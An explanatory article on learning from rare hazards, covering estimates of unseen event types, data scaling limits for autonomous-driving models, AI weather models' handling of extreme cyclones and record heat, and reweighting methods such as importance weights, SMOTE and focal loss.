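Suppose a team has recorded 1,000 hazardous events and sorted them into kinds, and 120 of the events are the only example of their kind. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 120/1,000, or 12%. This estimate comes from treating each recorded event in turn as if it were the next one and comparing it with the other 999, which contain no event of the same kind in 120 of the 1,000 cases.

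The method is convenient because the team doesn't need to know how many kinds exist. But the 12% is a share of future events, so it doesn't measure how many new kinds there are or how dangerous they might be.

The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones. If a fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow, or a hospital starts admitting children, the share of unseen hazards will probably be higher than 12%. Hazards that never get recorded, such as crashes that destroy the recorder, don't affect the estimate, however common they are.

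The events also need to be independent. One storm might produce 50 clips of cars reaching the same flooded junction. Those clips increase the total without adding any new kinds, so the estimate falls even though coverage has hardly improved. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts events. If it counts a dog and a deer in the road as separate kinds, it will have more one-offs than if it groups them as animals.

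*Effective Frontiers* (2026) calculates how quickly random sampling fills in a long tail. If the *k*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^α, with α greater than 1, the unseen share after *D* examples shrinks in proportion to:

*D*^(−(α − 1)/α)

When α is 2, four times as much data halves the unseen share. When α is 1.25, rare kinds make up more of the total, and halving the unseen share takes 32 times as much data. In that case, the team with 1,000 events would need about 32,000 to get from 12% to 6%. Requiring several examples of each kind increases the amount of data needed but doesn't change the exponent.

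### Better systems have fewer failures to study

Developers also learn from their own cars' mistakes, which become rarer as the cars improve. This is part of what Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". By Kalra and Paddock's method, measuring a failure rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures, so halving the rate doubles the mileage needed. Waymo would need about 450 million miles to have 96 serious-injury crashes to study at the human rate, but about 8.7 billion at its own rate of roughly three in 271 million miles.

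A large improvement makes it easier to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury figures demonstrate, but it leaves the developer with less information about the remaining failures. Those failures are also often more varied, because developers usually find and fix the common ones first.

### Mobileye's argument about the long tail

Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that learning from rare hazards is even slower than collecting them. They start from the fact that many driving situations have several right answers, while a recording shows only one. For example, a driver approaching a slow lorry might safely overtake it or stay behind it.

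In their simplified mathematical model, 90% of the training examples show a common situation with two equally good answers. Each example pushes the model's parameters towards whichever answer it happens to contain. These pushes mostly cancel out, but over *T* examples they leave random noise that grows with the square root of *T*. A hazard with frequency *p* appears about *pT* times, and it pushes in the same direction every time. The ratio of useful signal to noise is therefore roughly:

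*p* × √(*Td*)

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The model can learn the hazard reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires:

*T* ≈ 1/(*d* × *p*²)

Learning a hazard that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as much data, but recording it takes only ten times as much. In a long tail with α = 1.25, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data, while halving the share of unseen kinds takes 32 times as much.

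In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate that reducing the loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million would take about 10⁴⁰ times as much data and as many parameters. They assume that loss falls with the 0.1 power of the amount of data, which they describe as typical of modern deep learning.

Mobileye published both posts on the day it announced its own tools for finding and generating rare driving situations, so it had a commercial reason to argue that ordinary data isn't enough. The mathematics also depends on a small artificial network in which the right answer for each rare example can be arbitrary, so learning one rare case needn't help with any other. In real driving, a driver who has learned to avoid a fallen ladder has learned something about avoiding a fallen bicycle. The posts make a reasonable case that rare hazards can be disproportionately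 hard to learn, but 10⁴⁰ isn't a reliable estimate for a real car.

### What happens when driving models get more data?

Experiments with real driving data also show diminishing returns, though less extreme ones. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 4 million recorded demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. Doubling the data reduced the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's path by about 12% (a power law with an exponent of −0.188).

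They also ran the models in closed-loop simulation, where the surroundings react to the tested car. Safety scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

Adding examples of a specific rare manoeuvre was much more efficient. Zheng and colleagues increased the number of examples of one uncommon type of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836 while keeping the dataset the same size, and the path error for that manoeuvre fell by 33%. If the general trend applied to this manoeuvre, getting the same improvement by enlarging the whole dataset would take about eight times as much data, or some 17 million demonstrations instead of 2 million. That comparison is rough because the trend describes average error across all situations.

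Ordinary data also helped with situations that the training set didn't contain. Zheng and colleagues left out two of their 23 types of situation, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With more data, the model's error on these two types came much closer to its error on similar types it had trained on. It seems to have combined what it learned from fast driving and from avoiding obstacles at low speed. This result is encouraging, but an obstacle on a highway is a fairly easy combination, and the test measured path error rather than collisions.

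Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and measured how accurately the models predicted the car's position three seconds ahead. By their estimate, improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. The hours needed rise so steeply because their fitted curve levels off at an error only about 7% below what they had already reached.

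Part of that limit came from the model's size, since a larger model needed only about 3,000 hours to match a smaller one trained on 8,192. The data were also mostly uneventful, with 91.8% showing a car staying in its lane. In closed-loop simulation, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped increasing after 256 hours of training data, but the tests covered only two highway scenes with little traffic.

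Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) got a more favourable result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Failures in closed-loop simulation kept falling as they increased model size, data and computing power together. They suggest that earlier studies found less benefit partly because those studies compared models with different designs. But they counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or if the distance it travelled differed greatly from the human driver's. The failure count therefore includes ordinary differences in driving style as well as collisions, so a drop in it doesn't show that the model handles rare hazards better.

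The dataset covered 5.6 million miles, too few to reliably include the rarest hazards. If those miles were a random sample, there would be a 57% chance that they contained no example of a hazard that occurs on average once in 10 million miles.

Average error can improve without new footage. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes more than 200 training runs for models that generate driving video, in which repeating footage worked about as well as adding new footage. Repetition saves money, but it can't add a hazard that the original 5,500 hours never captured. Because averages can hide rare failures, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends stress tests alongside any prediction based on scaling.

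## What does a model do with a hazard it has seen rarely or never?

A model with only a few examples of a hazard often fails to learn it, because ordinary examples dominate its training. A model with no examples can sometimes still handle the hazard if its training data contain a similar one from another place. The clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can delete one kind of storm from the records, train a model on the rest and test it on real storms of that kind.

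### How ordinary data drown out a few hazards

At each training step, the algorithm computes a *gradient* for every example in a batch. The gradient describes how far and in which direction to change each parameter to do better on that example. The algorithm then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Because a batch is a random sample, the average only estimates the gradient for the whole training distribution. The variance of this estimate measures how much it differs from batch to batch.

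Liu and Feng proved a theorem about the scatter as part of their "curse of rarity". If a hazard has probability *p*, its rarity is *r* = −log₁₀ *p*, so a hazard in 1 of every 100,000 examples has a rarity of 5. The theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient from the same batch. The ordinary estimate averages every example's gradient. The critical-only estimate first replaces the gradient of every ordinary example with zero. Under two assumptions, both estimates are right on average, but:

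variance of the ordinary estimate ≥ 10ʳ × variance of the critical-only estimate

One assumption is that the gradients of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so they add only noise. The other is that the average squared gradient is the same for hazards as for examples in general.

The proof is short. Let *Y* be one parameter's gradient on a random example, let *I* be 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise, and let E mean the average over the training distribution. For a single example:

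critical-only variance = E[*Y*²*I*] − E[*Y*]² = *p* E[*Y*²] − E[*Y*]² ≤ *p* (E[*Y*²] − E[*Y*]²) = *p* × ordinary variance

The first equality relies on ordinary gradients cancelling out, and the second on gradient size being unrelated to the hazard. Because 1/*p* = 10ʳ, dividing by *p* gives the theorem. Larger batches reduce both variances by the same factor.

When *r* = 5, the ordinary variance is at least 100,000 times larger, so the typical error is at least about 316 times larger. In the collection of a million clips, ten show a person lying in the road. Suppose each of those ten pushes a certain parameter up by 1, while each ordinary clip pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The ten clips together push it up by 10. As in Mobileye's mathematical model, the ordinary clips mostly cancel out but leave noise, here typically about 1,000, which is 100 times the useful signal. Without the ordinary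 clips, the only randomness is in how many hazard clips the collection contains, which is ten, give or take about three.

Ignoring ordinary clips removes their noise but doesn't add any hazard clips. Most batches would still contain no one lying in the road, so their critical-only estimate would be zero.

Liu and Feng overstate their result when they conclude that the variance of the ordinary estimate grows exponentially with rarity. Because *r* is a logarithm, exponential growth in *r* only means growth in proportion to 1/*p*. Their conclusion also requires the critical-only variance to stay constant as the hazard gets rarer, but under their second assumption it shrinks roughly in proportion to *p* unless the gradients get larger. In the example, the ordinary clips produce noise of about 1,000 whether the hazard appears in 1 clip in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, while the signal falls from 1,000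 to 10. The practical problem is the same, because the model still can't pick out the hazard.

Both assumptions often fail. Liu and Feng developed the idea while training simulated vehicles to challenge a driverless car with dangerous manoeuvres. Those vehicles learn almost nothing about creating hazards from uneventful driving, so it is reasonable to assume that the gradients from it cancel out. But a model learning to drive gets most of what it knows from uneventful driving. If it were trained only on hazards, it might learn to brake hard on an empty road.

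Liu and Feng point out that the contribution from ordinary examples only has to be much smaller than the contribution from hazards, not exactly zero. This is still demanding for a hazard with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, because the average gradient on ordinary examples would have to be far below a hundred-thousandth of the average gradient on hazards.

The assumption that gradients are similar in size is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random and the model does badly on everything. The other assumption, that the model has little left to learn from ordinary clips, is more plausible later, so the two tend to hold at different times. By then the model makes small errors on ordinary clips and large ones on hazards, so its gradients are larger on hazards. If the average squared gradient on hazards is 100 times the overall average, the factor of 100,000 drops to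 about 1,000. The theorem explains why a few hazards get lost, but the factor of 100,000 hasn't been measured on any real driving model.

Some hazards consist of several errors in a row. Liu and Feng note that misidentifying an object in one video frame may not matter, but misidentifying it in many consecutive frames can cause a crash. Such a run of errors is much rarer than a single error, so developers have even fewer examples to learn from.

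### How a good score can hide a dangerous subgroup

A hazard can also be rare within a category that looks well covered. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 chest X-rays of patients with lung cancer. The tumour is in plain view in 950 of them, but in the other 50 it is small and partly hidden behind the heart. The model finds 98% of the visible tumours but only 20% of the hidden ones. Its overall detection rate of 94.1% looks good, and because all 1,000 images have the same label, "cancer", the results don't show that the model misses most of the hidden tumours.

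Detecting the hidden tumours better does little to lower the average error that training minimises, even though a small tumour may be the one doctors have the best chance of curing.

To find the failure, somebody has to score the hidden tumours separately, and the test set needs enough of them for that score to be reliable.

The heart models that Schubert and colleagues evaluated scored well on patients who had the catheter test but failed on those who had not. A team with outcomes only for tested patients would have missed that failure.

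Developers usually judge weather forecasts by their average error over the whole globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. A model could therefore forecast every cyclone badly and still have an excellent global score.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

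Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that takes the values of 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts them six hours ahead. Repeating this step produces a forecast for several days.

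Their data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. To remove cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale, they deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which was a quarter of the training data.

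The model might do worse simply because it had less data, so the researchers trained another version on a dataset of the same size and seasonal mix. For this one, they kept all the strong cyclones and deleted other moments at random. For each of two more versions, they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean. They trained each of the five versions five times from different random starting points, and each of the 25 runs took about a week on four high-end graphics processors.

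The test used the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, meaning their central pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. The researchers repeated each forecast from 51 slightly different estimates of the starting weather, and each version trained on worldwide data produced 5,100 forecasts from a given stage of the storms' development.

| What the researchers removed | Strong cyclones left in training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
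|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, sparing strong cyclones | All | About the same |
| Category 3–5 cyclones worldwide | None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the Western Pacific | Those in other oceans | Every tested storm in that ocean strengthened, many well past 970 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic | Those in other oceans | Every tested storm in that ocean strengthened, many well past 970 hPa |

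This failure appeared in the forecasts for Hurricane Lee, whose winds sped up by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. The two versions trained with strong cyclones from every ocean forecast this intensification about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The version trained without any strong cyclones produced 255 forecasts, and in all of them Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and the agreement among the forecasts would have made that prediction look reliable.

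The pattern was similar across the 20 storms. When forecasts began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for about a day, until the storm approached the limit of the training data. The predicted intensification then slowed sharply. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed that limit, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

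Standard scores did not reveal this failure. The version trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. It also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version did, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare. A weather service that checked only these scores could have adopted the model without knowing that it would miss the most destructive storms.

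The model failed even though its training data still contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released as moisture condenses. Wind speed rises steeply as pressure falls in the tropics, but the relationship is much looser elsewhere, so the model learned little about tropical cyclones from low pressures in other storms.

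Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model had failed because it hadn't learned the physics. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Neither the full version nor the one trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Yet the full version forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. The other version appears to have mainly lacked examples, and enforcing the balance might not have made up for their absence.

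The experiment covers only one model and one type of hazard, and the researchers chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they haven't tested this. The training data without strong cyclones excluded Categories 3 and 4 as well as Category 5, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on Category 4 storms could extrapolate to Category 5.

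Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm than removing them worldwide. Without the Western Pacific's strong cyclones, the model forecast 3 of that ocean's 13 test storms about as well as the full version did. This surprised the researchers, because the model could have inferred the location from its input data and learned that storms there never get very strong. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the moments removed from the worldwide version's training data, and the North Atlantic for about 9%, so both single-ocean versions still had many strong cyclones to learn from. Having fewer examples may explain why they still did worse than the full version.

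For a rare hazard, where a team collects its examples may matter less than whether it has any. But what the model learned transferred between storms that develop in the same way, and not between storms that merely had the same pressure.

### Do AI models underpredict record-breaking weather?

Sun and colleagues created their gap on purpose, while Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in real weather that was unprecedented at a given place. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. Weather in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times, counting each grid cell and time separately.

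Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, generally forecast ordinary weather better than HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further an event exceeded the previous record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that they behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

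Other researchers objected that this pattern can appear even in a perfect forecast. GraphCast and similar models give a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, and the old record is 39°C. The best single forecast by this measure is the average, 39°C. When the record is broken, the temperature is 40 or 42°C, so the forecast is 2°C too low on average. When the record is broken by more than 2°C, the temperature is 42°C and the forecast is 3°C too low. The forecast is too high on the other days, but a study of only record-breaking days leaves those out.

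Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general version. If μ is the ideal average forecast, *Z* is the outcome and *u* is the threshold for counting an event as extreme, then:

average error on selected events = μ − E[*Z* | *Z* > *u*] < 0

If the forecaster has the same information, raising *u* can only make the error more negative or leave it unchanged. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore don't prove that a model has or lacks a ceiling. FourCastNet's failure is stronger evidence of a ceiling because the researchers tested versions that differed only in their training data on the same storms.

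Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a second test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better. But they mostly judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's estimate of current conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that this choice can determine which model scores better. On heat records two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was about 1.4°C against either reference, while HRES's was 2.3°C against ERA5 and 0.9°C against ECMWF's estimate. When both models forecast a heat record, GraphCast was again more accurate against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's estimate.

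On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models against both references, which makes the wind results harder to dismiss. But they still depend on which cases the researchers select, because when both types of model forecast a wind record, the AI models were more accurate against ERA5.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang also co-wrote a later comparison that helps explain the disagreement, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It counted the records that each model missed in 2022 and the records each model forecast that did not happen. It included a newer AI model, Aurora, and combined forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

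| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were wrong | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed fewer records partly because it predicted them more often, with about 1.5 heat records forecast for every one that happened. It scores best when only observed records are considered, because that leaves out the extra false alarms. One alternative score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and all the AI models beat HRES on it at longer forecast lengths. After the researchers corrected for how readily each model predicts extremes, the models contained roughly the same amount of information, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

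For safety, the right score depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For every 100 heat records that happened, HRES missed about 47 and gave 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed about 73 and gave 11. If both mistakes are equally bad, Aurora is better. HRES becomes better once a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. An agency that warns people about deadly heat might well consider a miss that bad. But it could also issue warnings when Aurora's forecast comes close to the record, which would catch more records but give more false alarms.

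### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A fairer test uses the probability a model gives to a record. Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of dozens of possible futures, and the share that break the record estimates this probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, penalising both missed records and false alarms.

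Measured against ERA5, the AI systems scored 18–34% better on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records two days ahead. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three of the systems were 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse.

The researchers then counted only records that exceeded the old one by more than two standard deviations of the local year-to-year variation. The lead on heat grew to 55–62% in forecasts two days ahead. On wind, the gains shrank in longer forecasts, and at ten days two of the three leading systems were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

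The growing lead on extreme heat rests on only 28 readings above the higher threshold, and neighbouring readings may have come from the same heatwave. Much of the improvement also came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. On the 28 readings themselves, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble, even though its overall score for extreme heat was 61% better.

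There is better evidence that AI ensembles catch ordinary heat records. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted the 2022 records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records this way, depending on the forecast length, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, both AI systems. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics-based forecast made 12 and 36 hours earlier, while the AI forecasts gave a substantial chance of heat near that level.

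Wessel and colleagues checked these results against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, because the two standard reconstructions of the weather often disagree about whether a record happened. Only about half of the heat records in ERA5 also appear in ECMWF's own estimate. At the stations, the AI systems still missed fewer records than the physics-based ensemble (50–52% against 62–63%), but the gap was smaller. Measured against ECMWF's estimate, a simple statistical correction reduced the ensemble's miss rate to 9–16%. Much of the ensemble's disadvantage on misses was therefore a bias that forecasters could fix, although the AI systems kept their lead on scores that also count false alarms.

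Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of 2025's tropical cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 cases they could score. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. FourCastNet also predicted paths well and intensities poorly, but the cause may be different here, because FGN and GenCast had strong cyclones in their training data.

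One possible cause is that ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The AI models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed data. A dataset that includes every storm can still underrepresent the hazard if it records the storms as weaker than they were.

### A local record may not be new to the model

The results for heat don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because heat that breaks the record in one place may be common in another. London's heat in July 2022 broke the local record, but parts of Spain and India often get that hot, so a model trained on global data has many examples of such heat. The studies of record-breaking heat didn't remove those examples from the training data, so they can't show what a model would do without them. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

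In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square around Dubai. The flooding killed five people and caused about $3 billion in insured losses. The previous maximum in the period covering the training data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, was 33 millimetres. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GraphCast had predicted a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead, both above that maximum.

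The researchers consider two explanations. GraphCast might have *extrapolated* from weaker storms around Dubai to a stronger one, or it might have *translocated*, applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, with as much rain as Dubai's or more. The researchers also traced which parts of the world influenced GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, even for a forecast only six hours ahead.

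This supports translocation without proving it. A direct test would require removing the similar storms and training GraphCast again, which the researchers considered too expensive. Similar storms in the training data don't guarantee a good forecast. FuXi was trained on the same reconstruction of past weather and got the timing about right, but its five-day forecast stayed below the old maximum of 33 millimetres. GraphCast also did poorly on some of the heaviest storms in the northern hemisphere, including one over Florida in December 2023 that brought 90 millimetres in 12 hours.

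Conversely, weather can be new to a model even when no single measurement breaks a record. During the storm, the northward wind and humidity around Dubai were both high, but neither was unprecedented. Together, they carried more moisture north than in any earlier storm there in the training data. Searching for record values of wind or humidity alone would have missed what made the storm unusual, much as counting wet floors and crowded corridors separately would miss a robot's trouble with corridors that are both wet and crowded.

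Developers in other fields can apply the same distinction. If a carmaker has never recorded a flooded underpass in Phoenix, footage of one in Houston might help, because cars and water behave much the same way in both cities. Footage of shallow puddles might not help, even if they look similar on camera. This is an inference from storm forecasting, and nobody has shown that driving models can transfer what they learn about hazards between cities, as FourCastNet did between oceans.

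A team could find out how its model handles an unseen hazard by deleting every example of a known hazard from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on the deleted examples. *Generated storm lifecycles* used this approach for a model that creates artificial storms, withholding 96 extreme cases that included Hurricane Harvey.

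## Can the data already in hand be reweighted?

A team that can't record more examples of a hazard can make the ones it has count for more during training. This *reweighting* takes almost no extra effort, and it can correct a known mismatch between the data and the world. But the effect of the weights often fades as a large neural network trains, and models trained on artificially balanced data overstate how likely the rare event is.

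### Importance weights

Let *p*(*x*) be how often a situation *x* appears in the training data, and *q*(*x*) how often it appears in the target distribution, the mix of situations the team wants the model to handle well. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity behind the method, which for a model's loss is:

Σ *p*(*x*) × [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] × loss(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × loss(*x*)

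Each training example can be given the weight *q*/*p*, where *q* is its probability under the target distribution and *p* is its probability under the training distribution. The average weighted loss on the training distribution then equals the ordinary average loss on the target distribution, so the team can train for the target conditions even if it sampled them in the wrong proportions.

If the cameras miss nine in ten cases of a hazard, giving each recorded case a weight of 10 restores the true proportion, provided the team knows that proportion from an outside source. A rare hazard that appears in the data at its true rate gets a weight of 1, so a team that wants it to count for more has to choose a target distribution in which the hazard is more common than in reality. Choosing that distribution amounts to deciding how much worse a mistake on the hazard is than an ordinary mistake.

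### What large weights cost

In the million-clip example, ten clips show a person lying in the road. If each of those ten gets a weight of 10,000 and every other clip gets a weight of 1, the ten carry about 9% of the total weight instead of 0.001%.

The price is a noisier average, because a few clips dominate it. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

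(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,099,990² / (999,990 + 10 × 10,000²) ≈ 1,209

After this reweighting, an average over a million clips is about as noisy as one over 1,209 equally weighted clips, assuming that losses vary as much on ordinary clips as on hazards. If the hazard weights are raised to 100,000, so that hazards and ordinary clips count equally in total, the figure drops to 40. Still larger weights bring it closer to ten.

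Training also becomes uneven, because most batches still contain no clip of a person lying in the road. When one of the ten clips appears in a batch of 1,000, it has ten times the weight of the other 999 combined.

### Repeating, discarding and blending examples

*Oversampling* repeats the rare examples. Ten thousand copies of a clip add as much to the total loss as one clip with a weight of 10,000, and the copies are spread across the batches.

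*Undersampling* discards common examples instead. Keeping 1 in 10,000 ordinary clips produces the same ratio but leaves only about 100, and a driving model needs ordinary clips to learn how to drive.

Simpler models lose less precision when ordinary records are discarded. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the precision of the model's estimates depends on the number of rare events, not on the total number of records. When the features have little effect, Wang's formula implies that keeping only *k* ordinary records per event multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/*k*. Keeping one ordinary record per event therefore roughly doubles the variance, while keeping 100 adds only about 1%. Repeating the event records instead takes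 more computing and can make the estimates less precise.

*SMOTE*, a method from 2002, creates new rare examples by blending old ones. It takes a rare example *x*ᵢ, picks one of its five nearest rare neighbours *x*ⱼ, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

new example = *x*ᵢ + λ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), with λ between 0 and 1

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works that cite SMOTE. Researchers mostly use it on tables of measurements, since blending two video frames pixel by pixel would produce something like a double exposure. Papers that introduce a new version of SMOTE report that it beat the original in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. In independent studies, the gains shrink once researchers use a strong model and adjust its alarm threshold.

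Intharah and colleagues also estimate, from a random sample of 300 applications, that 37% of users resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Copies or blends of one patient's record can then land in both sets, so the model can score well on cases it has practically seen in training. For a rare hazard, this could make a model that has memorised ten examples look safe.

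Two other methods change the loss itself. *Focal loss* multiplies an example's loss by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With γ = 2, an example keeps a ten-thousandth of its loss when *s* is 99%, and 81% of its loss when *s* is 10%. The weight depends on how difficult an example is for the model rather than how rare it is, so a mislabeled frame can get a large weight.

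*Logit adjustment* adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to the model's score for that class during training, and leaves it out afterwards. For a hazard with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, this lowers the score by about 11.5, so the model has to learn a much higher raw score to compensate.

### Why the weights can wear off

Byrd and Lipton trained a neural network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one animal's photographs up to 256 times as heavily as the other's. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the photographs, most of the weightings no longer had a detectable effect. Networks trained with different weightings agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

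The weights also failed to correct the imbalance created when the researchers removed many photographs of one animal. Removing the photographs did change the network's answers, so Byrd and Lipton suggest undersampling as a possible alternative when data are plentiful.

The weights fade because a large network can get every training example right. It then no longer has to trade mistakes on cats against mistakes on dogs, and the weights act only on the small loss that remains. Let *m* be the margin, which measures how firmly the model gives the right answer. When *m* is large, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is roughly exp(−*m*), so an example with weight *w* contributes:

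*w* × exp(−*m*) = exp(−(*m* − ln *w*))

A weight of 10,000 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 10,000, or about 9.2. Margins keep growing during training, though more and more slowly, so this fixed amount matters less and less.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a version of this for models that draw a straight boundary between two classes. If such a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, the weights change how quickly the model approaches its final boundary, but not where that boundary lies. If the classes overlap, the weights do change where the boundary ends up.

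In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied that the cause is the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They replaced the exponential with a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/*m*. A weight of 10,000 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10,000, however large the margin grows. In tests on photographs, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in accuracy. Weights larger than the frequency ratio worked better, and in their mathematical model a ratio of 10 to 1 calls for a weight of about 1,000. Undersampling was again competitive. They add that the effect of logit adjustment fades like that of ordinary weights unless developers stop training early or limit the size of the parameters.

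Developers often stop training early anyway. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four. A driving model that makes a few passes through millions of clips may therefore keep much of the benefit of reweighting. But if its developers repeat ten hazard clips 10,000 times each, the model could memorise them well before training ends, because it sees each clip 10,000 times in a single pass.

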